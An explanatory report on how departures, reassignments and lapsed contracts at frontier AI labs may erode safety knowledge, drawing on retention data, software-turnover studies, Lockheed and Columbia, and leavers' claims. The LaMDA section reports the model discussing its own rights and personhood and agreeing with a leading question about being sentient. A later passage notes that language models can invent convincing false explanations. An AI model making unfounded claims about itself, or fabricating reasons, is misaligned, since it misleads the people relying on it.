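# Departing AI developers: what they claim, and how staff and contract changes affect safety

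## How AI laboratories lose people and contracts, and what goes with them

A few companies, known in the field as frontier laboratories or labs, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and Meta and xAI run their own programmes. Their staff include the researchers and engineers who train the models, and safety teams, whose main work is to find, measure or reduce the harm an AI system could do. Data workers, whom contractors usually hire and pay, also do much of the work. They label data, rate model answers and write test prompts. The labs supply their systems to customers, including governments, under fixed-term contracts.

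Since 2018, some of these arrangements have ended in public disputes, usually because the departing person or company made an accusation about the system or the employer. These disputes raise two separate questions, whether anyone can check the accusation and whether the departure itself made the system less safe. A leaver may be right about a danger that existed long before the resignation. Someone who leaves without making an accusation may have been the only person who knew why a safeguard existed.

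### Six ways the work ends

Resignation gets the most attention. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) lists several resignations, including two in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left Google for OpenAI, and within a day John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. People who resign choose when to leave, and a notice period may give them some weeks to hand over their work. Their knowledge may then go unused for months. DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months, during which they receive normal pay but do no active work (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*).

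In a dismissal, the employer ends a person's job for a reason specific to them, such as conduct or performance. The person often loses access to documents and systems the same day, so there may be no handover. Afterwards, both sides have an interest in how the dismissal is described.

Redundancy is different because the employer abolishes the post, whoever holds it. SignalFire (2026), the annual report of a venture capital firm that tracks technology hiring, lists Cisco, Block, Meta, Atlassian, Cloudflare and LinkedIn among companies with recent layoffs. It notes that Cisco cut roughly 4,000 jobs despite record quarterly revenue. An employer that chooses posts by function or cost can remove a whole group at once, including the colleague who would have remembered the group's work.

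Reassignment is the easiest loss to miss, since the person stays with the company and only their work on the project stops. According to Nolan, the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had moved most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors to other work during the preceding year. Some went to Gemini projects, and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company under the same parent. Separately, 13 of the paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind. A turnover count would include those 13 but omit everyone who was reassigned. For the project, reassignment differs from departure in degree, because a reassigned colleague can still answer a question if somebody thinks to ask, but no longer attends the meetings where it would come up.

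Moving resources away from a line of research can also lead researchers to leave. The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT* describes OpenAI moving staff and computing power from experimental research to its chatbot. The article is a secondhand account that relies on another publication's interviews with ten current and former employees. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, resigned in January after the company repeatedly turned down his requests for more computing power, according to people close to him. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, disputes the general picture and says foundational research still uses most of the company's computing power. If the account is right, a line of research can decline while everyone working on it is still employed.

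A contract lapses if nobody renews it when its term runs out, or a party can terminate it early. Both sides know the date of a lapse in advance and could plan a handover. But if a lab hires data workers through a contractor, it may have no direct way to ask them questions once the work stops. Termination gives less warning and often follows a quarrel. If the terminated contract was for supplying an AI system, the customer may lose access to the engineers who understand the system, and the supplier can no longer see how the customer uses it.

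People also leave in groups. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start a company, and two more AlphaFold researchers followed Jumper to Anthropic. A count of departures doesn't show whether people left together, but this matters to the team they leave. When only two people know why a decision was made, one can explain it to the other's replacement unless both leave at once.

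### What a safety team knows

Institutional memory is an organisation's knowledge of its past decisions and failures, and the reasons for them. Some of it is in people's memories, some is in documents, and some survives only as routine, such as a review that staff hold before every release because they always have. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people have not written down, and often cannot.

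Suppose a safety team tests whether a model can help with computer break-ins, and company policy requires extra safeguards if it scores above 40. The policy may not record why the threshold is 40. Perhaps the team first proposed 30 and raised it because the scoring program gave credit for harmless answers, or perhaps 40 was a compromise that everyone meant to revisit when the next model arrived. A successor who finds only the number cannot tell whether it includes a margin of safety, and has little basis for disagreeing with a product manager who thinks 45 would do just as well.

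The same team will know which of its tests mislead. One test may have leaked into the training data, so that a good result shows memory rather than ability. Another may give low scores whenever the model has too few attempts or poor tools, and people are less likely to question a low score on a dangerous skill because they hoped for it. The people who ran these tests learned to distrust them by drawing wrong conclusions from them. The team may also remember near-misses, such as when someone switched off a safeguard for an experiment and forgot about it until a colleague noticed the evening before a release. Because nothing happened, there may be no incident report, and the only trace may be one engineer's habit of checking.

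The team could write some of this down in an afternoon, most obviously the reason for the 40. The ability to spot a transcript that looks wrong is harder to pass on, because the person who has it may not be able to explain what looks wrong about it. A successor learns this, if at all, by working alongside that person for a while. A handover document therefore recovers part of the loss, and how much depends on which kind of knowledge mattered.

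Labs do keep some records of failure. In SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), Nick Lewis, who runs recruiting for Anthropic's commercial teams, says detailed postmortems of failed experiments are an established practice there. This is weak evidence about safety work, since he is a recruiter describing his employer's attractions. But a postmortem is the right sort of document because it preserves reasons as well as results.

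What a leaver knows usually stays in the field. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the labs as a single, closely connected ecosystem that hires from the same small pool. Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the movement of technical staff, found that of the people who left DeepMind's research and advanced-engineering roles in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. General skill in testing models is useful at other labs and may make a rival's systems safer. But knowledge of why DeepMind set a particular threshold is of little use elsewhere, and confidentiality may bar the leaver from sharing it. Axios also points out that frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay. It does not measure these effects, though researchers have measured effects of turnover in other industries.

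### What the turnover figures measure

Turnover is the rate at which people leave an organisation, usually given as a share of staff per year. Retention rate is the share of people hired at a given time who still work there after a stated period. SignalFire (2025) published two-year retention rates of 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and, for comparison, 64% at Meta.

SignalFire's 80% retention figure for Anthropic describes people who joined a young and much smaller company, most of them before the rush that followed ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. SignalFire took employees hired at least two years earlier and counted those still there at the end of their second year. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, dates the Anthropic group to hires between 2021, when the company was founded, and early 2023. Nolan's 2025 description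 of the group as people hired over the last two years cannot be right, since most of them would not yet have had two years in which to leave. The figure doesn't show whether people who joined later stay as long, and SignalFire's 2026 edition gives no new retention rates for the labs.

The data come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and update when they choose. Jackson mentions two engineers who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without changing their public profiles. The Meta figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI division separately, and SignalFire excluded xAI because it was too new. Profiles also don't reliably show whether someone resigned or lost the job, and the published rates do not separate safety staff from other employees.

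SignalFire manages about $3 billion, invests in young AI companies and uses its hiring data to help them recruit. Its article with Lewis, two months after the report, presented Anthropic's retention as a model for startups. The firm therefore has a stake in the industry it measures, though that doesn't make the 80% wrong, and anyone with the same profiles could recount it. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) acknowledged that the newer labs had too little history to include in its long-term retention analysis. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also noted their short histories and small headcounts.

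SignalFire's two-year retention rates can be converted to annual losses for comparison with other annual rates, assuming the same share of a group leaves each year. If 80% of Anthropic's staff remain after two years, the share remaining after one year is the square root of 0.80, or about 0.894, so the annual loss is about 11%. For OpenAI, the square root of 0.67 is about 0.819, so the annual loss is about 18%. These annual figures are calculated here, not reported by SignalFire, and they are averages at best because real departures bunch, for example around the dates when shares vest. The 11% is not evidence that Anthropic does worse than the 12 large technology companies where SignalFire reports attrition of about 9% among engineers. The 9% covers engineers of every length of service, whereas the 11% covers all kinds of staff in their first two years.

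Zeki's figures, which Nolan published in August 2026, measure how many people a company hires for each one who leaves. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Zeki also estimates that research and engineering headcount has grown by about 27% a year at DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic.

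| Company | Two-year retention (SignalFire, 2025) | Annual loss at a constant rate (arithmetic) | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Headcount growth per year (Zeki) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) | not given |

Zeki, also called Zeki Research, tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. It relies on public information and may undercount them. It leaves out managers and executives, which matters here because the head of a safety team may remember the most. Zeki supplies information on talent to governments, companies and foundations, so it too has a commercial interest in the subject. A company that hires very fast will have a high ratio even if its losses are ordinary, so a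 high ratio need not mean that few people leave.

The two firms' figures for Anthropic differ widely. SignalFire estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta hired two to three engineers for each one who left in 2025, while Zeki has 22 hires per departure for Anthropic. By a rough calculation, if a staff of 100 grew by Zeki's 152% in a year, to 252, about 7 people would leave at 22 hires per departure and 76 at 3. A loss of 76 is very hard to reconcile with SignalFire's 80% retention. The most likely explanation is that the firms counted different jobs over different months, and that SignalFire's broader class of engineers grew more slowly. Until someone resolves the difference, it is safer to use the ratios to follow one company over time within one dataset than to rank companies.

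### Growth thins memory too

An organisation can lose institutional memory through rapid growth, even if nobody leaves. Zeki estimates that OpenAI's staff grew by 97% in a year. At that rate, a lab that starts with 100 people and loses none ends the year with 197, of whom 97, or 49%, are newcomers. The share of newcomers would be 60% at Anthropic's growth rate of 152%, and 21% at DeepMind's 27%.

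Departures raise newcomers' share of the staff further. OpenAI made 5.7 hires per departure, and if everyone who left had been there at the start of the year, newcomers would make up about 60% of its staff instead of 49%. The same correction raises Anthropic's share from 60% to about 63%. On these figures, most of the dilution at both companies comes from growth. Anthropic has the best retention rate and also the largest share of newcomers.

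After two years of 152% annual growth, even with no departures, only about one person in six would have been there at the start. At 97%, it would be about one in four. Most of the people working under a threshold that a team set two years ago would then have joined after it was set.

These calculations rest on estimates, and the growth rates cover research and engineering across the whole company. A safety team may grow faster or slower than that. Many new hires also come from rival labs, where they have seen tests fail, and a growing company has more people to write things down if it chooses to use them for that. Still, a low turnover rate alone is weak evidence that a lab's staff still know the reasons for its practices.

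### Testing a claim, and testing an effect on safety

A public claim by someone who has left an AI laboratory raises four questions. What could the speaker have known, given their job and when they held it? Can anyone check the claim? Is there support for it that does not depend on the speaker, such as a document, current staff or sworn testimony? And what did the speaker gain or lose by making it?

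The first question often divides a statement into two parts. When Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT, she wrote that an erosion of the company's principles "may already be underway", as Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports. A researcher can know at first hand what a company was planning, but can only forecast how the plan will affect users.

The last question needs care, because speaking out can bring financial loss or gain. In 2025, Nolan cited reports that OpenAI had offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million, with equity increases of $20 million or more, to keep people from joining a rival startup. Someone may turn down sums like that in order to speak, while a person who leaves to found a competitor has a company to promote, and may still be right. Knowing what the speaker stands to gain or lose helps readers decide how much corroboration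 to ask for, but not whether the claim is true. The same four questions apply to the company's reply, since the people who write it usually hold shares.

Judging whether the loss of a person or team affected safety means finding out what they knew that others did not, whether they handed that knowledge over, what failed afterwards, and whether any evidence links the failure to the loss.

Most arguments about departures rely on timing, such as a model misbehaving some months after a safety researcher leaves. But a lab that is losing people is often also growing, releasing faster and changing its tests, and any of these could be the cause. Linking the problem to the departure requires more specific evidence, such as an incident review that finds nobody knew a check existed, or a message in which a successor asks what an alarm means and gets no answer. A comparison with a similar team that kept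 its people would also help, though labs seldom publish enough to make one.

AlphaFold is not a safety project, but it illustrates fairly well how the questions work in practice. Its authors plainly held rare knowledge. Many have gone and most were reassigned, but colleagues can still put questions to some of those who moved. Nolan reports the losses but no resulting failure. The test therefore gives no evidence of harm, but it doesn't rule harm out, because a reporter would not have heard about a problem that staff caught in time or never noticed.

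## What other industries have measured about turnover and safety

Turnover and its effects are easier to study in other software projects than in AI laboratories. Version-control systems record who changed each file and when, bug trackers record what went wrong later, and researchers can match the two. In aerospace, an economist has estimated how fast an aircraft factory lost its experience, and investigators of a fatal shuttle accident examined a transfer of engineering work that finished the month the shuttle launched. Most of this research measures defects, labour or profits instead of safety, so applying it to safety requires further argument.

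### Leavers, newcomers and software defects

In 2008, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, tested whether facts about Microsoft's engineers could predict which parts of Windows Vista would fail. They studied 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up the product, with more than 50 million lines of code in total. For each binary they calculated eight measures of how the company had organised the work, including the number of engineers who had edited the code and had left Microsoft by the release date. Other measures included the number of editing engineers who still worked there, the number of edits, and the number of departments that had made a substantial share of the edits. They classed each binary as failure-prone or not based on its failures in the first six months after release.

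The researchers trained a statistical model on a random two-thirds of the binaries and used it to classify the remaining 1,136, repeating this with 50 random splits. On average, 87% of the binaries the model flagged were failure-prone (its precision), and it flagged 84% of the failure-prone ones (its recall). A model based on how much code engineers had changed had about 79% precision and 80% recall. One based on the number of bugs found before release had 74% precision and 63% recall.

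Nagappan and colleagues report these results for all eight measures together and give no separate effect for leavers, although a procedure for discarding unhelpful measures kept all eight. Even a separate effect would be hard to interpret, because a binary with many former engineers is probably old and heavily edited, and its age or the edits could make it fail even if no knowledge was lost. A later study of the same product, *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors* (2010), reached precision and recall above 90% using runs of repeated code changes, with no information about who had left.

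Audris Mockus's 2010 study of a large telephone-switching project at Avaya, reviewed in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (Aranda, 2011), measured departures and arrivals separately. Customers were more likely to report defects where people had recently left the organisation. An influx of newcomers had no such association, perhaps because managers gave them simple tasks at first. Together, Mockus's measures of organisational change explained over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, though technical complexity mattered more. Departures alone account for at most that share.

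Avaya was laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing at the time. A company in that position may also cut testing, which would produce defects even if the people who left had no special knowledge. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, therefore repeated the analysis on Google's Chrome browser, whose team was growing quickly. After adjusting for the number of developers who shared each part of the code, they found the opposite result. Having more leavers was associated with fewer defects, and so was having more joiners.

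The adjustment is reasonable, since code that many people work on will have more people leaving, more people joining and more bugs. But Donadelli and colleagues also studied directories rather than files, and measured changed lines rather than total lines as Mockus had, so either the company or the method could explain the difference. They called the result unexpected. A dissertation, *The impact of knowledge loss on software projects*, reports the same Chrome finding, so it doesn't count as a second confirmation. It also reports that knowledgeable developers, not newcomers, took over abandoned code, which could limit the harm a departure does.

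In *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (2015), Foucault, Palyart and colleagues studied five open-source projects over two successive six-month periods. They counted people who worked on a project only in the first period as leavers, and those who worked on it only in the second as newcomers. Stayers worked on the same module, or part of the project, in both. The researchers measured how much code each group had changed in each module and identified bug fixes by hand, because automatic methods were too inaccurate.

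The table gives the range in which each correlation probably lies (a 95% confidence interval). A range entirely above zero means modules with more of that group's work also needed more bug fixes for their size.

| Project | Modules | Newcomers' work | Leavers' work | Stayers' work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angular.JS | 26 | 0.12 to 0.69 | −0.56 to 0.16 | 0.23 to 0.83 |
| Ansible | 29 | −0.21 to 0.68 | −0.30 to 0.70 | −0.15 to 0.76 |
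| Jenkins | 60 | 0.30 to 0.75 | −0.05 to 0.51 | 0.05 to 0.63 |
| JQuery | 23 | −0.02 to 0.73 | −0.40 to 0.44 | 0.09 to 0.84 |
| Rails | 46 | 0.09 to 0.57 | −0.23 to 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.58 |

Foucault and colleagues concluded that newcomers' activity harms quality, and they found no significant link for leavers. But stayers' activity also correlates clearly with more fixes in four of the five projects, which suggests that busy modules need more fixes whoever works on them. The researchers tried to separate newcomers' effect from the size of a module and the number of people working on it, and could not. The ranges for leavers are so wide that the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Open-source contributors also come and go far more than employees do. At least 80% of the developers in these projects were newcomers or leavers throughout, and many of those who left took little knowledge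 with them because they had never had much.

The software used to extract the data can also affect the results. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, reran three influential studies of this general type with four different extraction tools. The broad conclusions of two studies held, but the third's measurements shifted enough to change its conclusion.

### How a team finds out what it has lost

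Statistical studies of this sort have to treat a person as either present or gone. *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice* (Robillard, 2021) examines cases in between. Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies, 17 in the maintenance department of a multinational and the rest at two small firms. They described 41 situations in which the team lost knowledge because someone was absent. He classified these by whether the absence was permanent, whether colleagues could plan for it, and whether they could still reach the person afterwards.

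Moving to another team in the same company sometimes had the same effect as leaving the company. Former colleagues were busy and didn't answer emails for weeks, or said they no longer remembered the feature they had built. Interviewees were also reluctant to bother someone who had been gone for a while. The AlphaFold authors whom DeepMind reassigned can still answer questions, but on this evidence their answers will probably get worse over time.

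A reduced contract had a similar effect at one of the small firms. Its client cut a project from four full-time developers to about eight hours of work a month. The same people remained responsible for the system, but they began to forget details they had used every day but never documented. In another case, two weeks' notice felt sudden because the person leaving had built a new function alone and the colleagues who should have learned it were busy.

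Documents were less useful than one might expect. One interviewee described handover recordings that disappeared when someone cleaned up the files of the person who had left. Another needed the expert's help just to find the right document. A manager who had never run the program alone took notes during a handover but later had trouble understanding them.

Robillard recruited 27 people through personal contacts and asked them to recall times when knowledge had been lost or held by only a few. His interviews therefore show how such losses happen, but not how common they are. Nine of the 27 answered a follow-up survey, and eight of those agreed that his classification fitted their experience.

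In *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams*, Shafiq, Mayr-Dorn and colleagues (2022) sorted the text of 300,000 issues and 1.3 million comments from 518 open-source projects into topics, and identified the main holder of knowledge about each one. When that person left abruptly, the remaining team's familiarity with the topic tended to fall. The researchers inferred familiarity from what people wrote about, so some of the drop could have occurred because a topic had stopped mattering.

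### Forgetting at Lockheed

Factories usually need less labour per unit as they gain experience building a product. Economists' standard learning curve assumes that none of this experience is lost. C. Lanier Benkard tested that assumption in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), using the labour Lockheed needed to build its L-1011 TriStar airliner. After Lockheed cut production sharply in the mid-1970s, the hours needed per aircraft rose, whereas under the standard curve they would have kept falling.

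Benkard let experience decay. In simplified form, his model is

E(t) = δ × E(t−1) + q(t−1),

where E is the stock of experience in a month, q is the number of aircraft built in the previous month, and δ is the share of old experience that survives from one month to the next. The standard learning curve sets δ at 1. Benkard's estimate was about 0.96. Losing 4% a month sounds slow, but 0.96 multiplied by itself twelve times is about 0.61, so nearly 40% of the stock would disappear in a year. With no new production, half would be gone in about 17 months. He also found that experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to another.

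Benkard inferred the decay from labour hours and production, without tracing what individual workers knew when they left. Turnover and layoffs are an obvious explanation, but some of the loss may have come from people who stayed and got out of practice, as Robillard's developers did. Labour hours also don't measure safety. An aircraft that takes longer to build costs more, but it may be just as safe if inspectors catch the extra mistakes.

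### The Columbia debris analysis

The space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, during re-entry, hot gas entered the wing through the damage, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August, describes in detail how engineers judged the damage while the crew were still in orbit.

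Boeing, a contractor, did much of this work. It estimated damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles with a mathematical model called Crater, which predicted how deeply debris would cut into a tile from properties such as the debris's size and speed. Engineers at Boeing's site in Huntington Beach, California, had always run or supervised these analyses. Boeing finished moving the responsibility to Houston in January 2003, the month Columbia launched. That mission was the first in which the Huntington Beach engineers had no direct part.

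The Houston engineer who ran Crater was trained and certified but had used the model only twice before. According to the board, the engineer had reservations about using it on such a large piece of foam but did not consult the more experienced people in California.

The reservations were justified. Crater's developers had calibrated it with debris of up to about 3 cubic inches, and no test data covered pieces close to the size of the one that struck. The largest piece the team considered was 640 times that 3-cubic-inch volume, and the board's best later estimate was 400 times.

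Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in earlier tests and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. But those tests had used small debris, so they did not show that Crater would also overestimate damage from a piece hundreds of times larger. For the wing's leading edge, which is carbon composite and not tile, the engineers used separate data from ice impacts and reasoned that foam would do less damage because it is lighter. After the accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at a leading-edge panel and made a hole roughly 16 inches across.

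The board did not establish that the engineers in Huntington Beach, California, would have reached a different answer. Someone who had used Crater for years might well have known why it usually overestimated damage, which is tacit knowledge that certification does not pass on. But the fatal hole was in the leading edge, which Crater did not model. A better reading of the tile result could therefore have helped only indirectly, for example by strengthening the engineers' case for photographs of the wing, which managers declined to obtain.

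The board described the transfer and the engineer's inexperience as part of how the damage analysis went wrong, but did not mention either in its formal statement of the accident's causes. It attributed the organisational failure to years of tight budgets and schedule pressure, reliance on past success instead of sound engineering, and barriers that stopped safety information from reaching decision-makers. The evidence therefore links the transfer fairly firmly to the poor analysis but only weakly to the deaths. Hazardous industries have a practice for assessing such transfers in advance, called management of organisational change.

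### Small average effects, and the case for newcomers

Losing people does not usually seem to do serious damage to an organisation's performance. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find only a modest link between the two. In *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (2013), Park and Shaw combined 110 independent samples and found a correlation of −0.15 between total turnover and performance. Squaring that figure shows that turnover accounts for about 2% of the variation in performance. Hancock and colleagues published a separate meta-analysis the same year and found an average correlation of only −0.03, with stronger effects in some settings.

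In Park and Shaw's results, the correlation was −0.15 for resignations and −0.17 for redundancies, but −0.01 for dismissals. This is plausibly because employers tend to dismiss people whose work they won't miss, whereas resignations and redundancies also remove people they needed. Causation could also run the other way, since a failing company gives its staff reasons to leave and cuts jobs.

Performance in these studies usually means something like productivity, sales or profit, so a company can lose its only expert on a rare hazard and still do well on these measures. Averages also hide uneven losses. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2021), a page on the software research review site It Will Never Work in Theory, covers work by Peter Rigby and colleagues on Chrome and a project at Avaya. They found that such projects can suffer knowledge losses more than three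 times the expected loss. This matters for laboratories that have lost several senior people at once.

Turnover can also improve an organisation. Foucault and colleagues cite research in which knowledge becomes outdated and inward-looking when nobody new arrives. James March modelled this mathematically in his 1991 paper *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. In his model, members gradually adopt the organisation's beliefs while the organisation learns from its best-informed members. Once everyone agrees, learning stops, even if they are wrong. A moderate flow of recruits keeps the learning going. Recruits know less on average than the people they replace, but more of what they know is new to the organisation.

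Columbia offers some support for this. Foam had come off the tank on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, so experienced managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern before the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, when each safe flight with eroded seals made the next launch easier to approve. A newcomer is better placed to ask why a known fault is tolerated, but this helps only if somebody listens. The least experienced Crater user had doubts about the model, but they had no effect.

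### What plausibly applies to AI laboratories

Robillard's findings should carry over best, because they concern how people forget, hand over work and look for explanations, which doesn't depend on the product. The Crater problem also has a close parallel in safety testing. A laboratory checks a test on the models it has, then applies it to a more capable one, where nobody yet knows if the test still works. The person who built the test is most likely to know its valid range. If that person has left, a successor may take a reassuring score at face value, or explain away a worrying one because the test "always" overestimates. This inference rests on a single accident, so we can't tell from it how often this would happen.

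The defect studies apply much less well to AI laboratories because their results conflict on the direction of the effect. The laboratories as a whole are more like the growing Chrome team than Avaya during its layoffs, but a safety team that loses its budget inside a growing company may be closer to Avaya. Vista's users saw crashes and Avaya's customers reported faults, but when a weak safety test misses a dangerous ability, people may not find out until somebody uses it. A laboratory could therefore lose important knowledge with no rise in reported defects.

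Rapid growth makes these comparisons harder because, by Zeki Research's estimates, it leaves OpenAI and Anthropic with many new staff. Windows Vista also had many new engineers. Only 33% had contributed code to the released versions of Windows XP or Windows Server 2003, although 61% reported to managers who had. A large project can evidently ship with mostly new people. Experienced managers may supply some of the knowledge that new staff lack, but a young laboratory has fewer people who could do this.

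The speed of hiring may matter more than the number of newcomers. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Does Adding Manpower Also Affect Quality?* (2011) discusses a study by Andrew Meneely and colleagues in which adding people was associated with better software later, but adding them faster than in previous months was associated with worse software. The study found a correlation in one networking product, so it doesn't establish a safe hiring rate for other teams. Still, it is a reason to look at how quickly a safety team has had to absorb new people, as well as how many it has lost.

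Benkard's 4% a month should not be applied to AI laboratories, because Lockheed's workers repeated similar tasks on similar aircraft for years, while laboratories replace their models within months. Much of what a departing employee knows about an old model would soon lose its value even if they stayed. Short cycles also give a team frequent chances to correct a bad test, but less time to train a successor before the next release. Knowledge of why a company chose a threshold or safeguard stays useful longer, because the company may apply the same rule to several generations of models.

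Barkett and colleagues add that NASA and Boeing drifted into failure despite mature procedures and decades of operating experience, whereas the leading AI laboratories are at most a little over a decade old. More of a laboratory's safety practice may therefore depend on the judgement of particular people, and losing them could do more harm than it would at an airline or a nuclear plant. Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy and have no turnover data. They also chose cases that ended in disaster, so they cannot estimate how often the same conditions end harmlessly.

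Laboratories have language models, which Lockheed and NASA lacked. Chua and Ajila (2026), in *Knowledge Lever Risk Management for Software Engineering*, propose that these models could write up decisions as people make them and partly reconstruct the reasons for old ones from code and its history. In their simulation, a full programme that combined such uses with mentoring, documentation and other ordinary measures raised a project's stock of knowledge by 63.8%. But they chose the simulation's weights for illustration, so the figure doesn't measure any real team. They also warn that a model can produce a convincing but false explanation. A successor who reads an invented reason for a safety threshold may be less likely to question the threshold than one who finds no reason.

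## Claims made on leaving: LaMDA in 2022 and the resignations of 2026

Studies of turnover count the people who left but seldom record what they said. Several people made public claims when they left AI laboratories in 2022 and 2026. Blake Lemoine made a claim about the nature of a system, Zoë Hitzig about a business plan, Mrinank Sharma about a company's conduct, and Jacob Coxon about danger and intent. The four questions for testing a leaver's claim apply to each.

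### Lemoine and LaMDA

From autumn 2021, Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, had the fairly narrow job of talking to LaMDA to see whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was Google's system for generating chatbots, and the public could not yet use it. Nitasha Tiku's *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022), in The Washington Post, reports that Lemoine talked to LaMDA about religion, noticed that its replies dealt with its own rights and personhood, and became convinced that it was sentient, meaning that it had experiences and feelings. In April 2022 he sent executives a document, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, which included a long interview with the system.

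Lemoine's job was to check LaMDA for hateful language, which gave him plenty of access to what it wrote. Neither he nor anyone else at Google had a special way to tell whether LaMDA felt anything. He told Tiku that he had reached his conclusion as a priest rather than as a scientist, and had then tried to run experiments to support it.

When Lemoine published the interview in June 2022, he explained that he and a colleague had combined several sessions with LaMDA into one conversation. They had reworded some of their own questions for readability and marked them as edited, but said they had not changed LaMDA's replies. According to Business Insider, the version for executives included a further disclosure that the pair had sometimes reordered exchanges and cut digressions. None of this suggests that anyone invented a reply. But a language model generates each reply from the conversation so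 far, so moving or removing an exchange hides part of what produced the answer. Readers also couldn't see the duller answers that the pair left out.

Lemoine's questions weaken the interview as evidence more than his editing does. Early on, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. LaMDA agreed. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered that it was a dialogue agent. Lemoine said this was because she had treated it like a robot. He was probably right, but the same explanation weakens his own evidence, because he had treated LaMDA like a person.

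Google's description of the system gives a reason to expect this. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google trained it on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text, which must include many people describing their feelings. Google then adjusted it using human ratings of whether its replies were sensible, specific and interesting. At a demonstration in 2021, Google had LaMDA answer questions in the first person as the planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

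Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why the interview could not settle the question:

odds of sentience after reading = odds before reading × P(transcript if sentient) ÷ P(transcript if not sentient).

A system trained in this way would be likely to write fluent claims about its feelings whether or not it had any. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore close to 1, and the claims hardly change the odds that the system is sentient. The denial that Tiku received is just as uninformative. A better test would use behavior that only a sentient system would be likely to show, but researchers did not agree on what that would be.

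Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, and Jen Gennai, who ran its Responsible Innovation team, looked into Lemoine's document and rejected its conclusion. A spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed the concerns and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and plenty of evidence against it. He also said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA without making similar claims. Lemoine's reading was therefore unusual, but the other engineers had no better way than he did to tell whether a machine has feelings. Google later added that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews, but did not say that these had examined sentience.

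Google put Lemoine on paid leave in June 2022 and dismissed him in July. It called his claims wholly unfounded, but said it dismissed him for persistently violating its employment and data-security policies, including the duty to protect product information. By then he had published the interview, invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and talked to someone from the House Judiciary Committee. The dismissal is therefore evidence of how Google regarded his disclosures, but not evidence about LaMDA itself.

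### Hitzig and advertising in ChatGPT

Hitzig's warning is easier to check, at least in part, because OpenAI has confirmed the plan she objected to. In January 2026 it announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for US adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from answers and away from topics such as health and politics, and keep users' conversations from advertisers. The test began on 9 February. Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned the same day and explained why in The New York Times two days later.

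In passages BBC News quotes, she says people tell chatbots about their medical fears, relationship problems and beliefs about God. She argues that advertising built on this record could let a company manipulate users in ways nobody yet understands. She also warned, according to Scripps News, that a system built to hold people's attention can make them feel more dependent on it for support.

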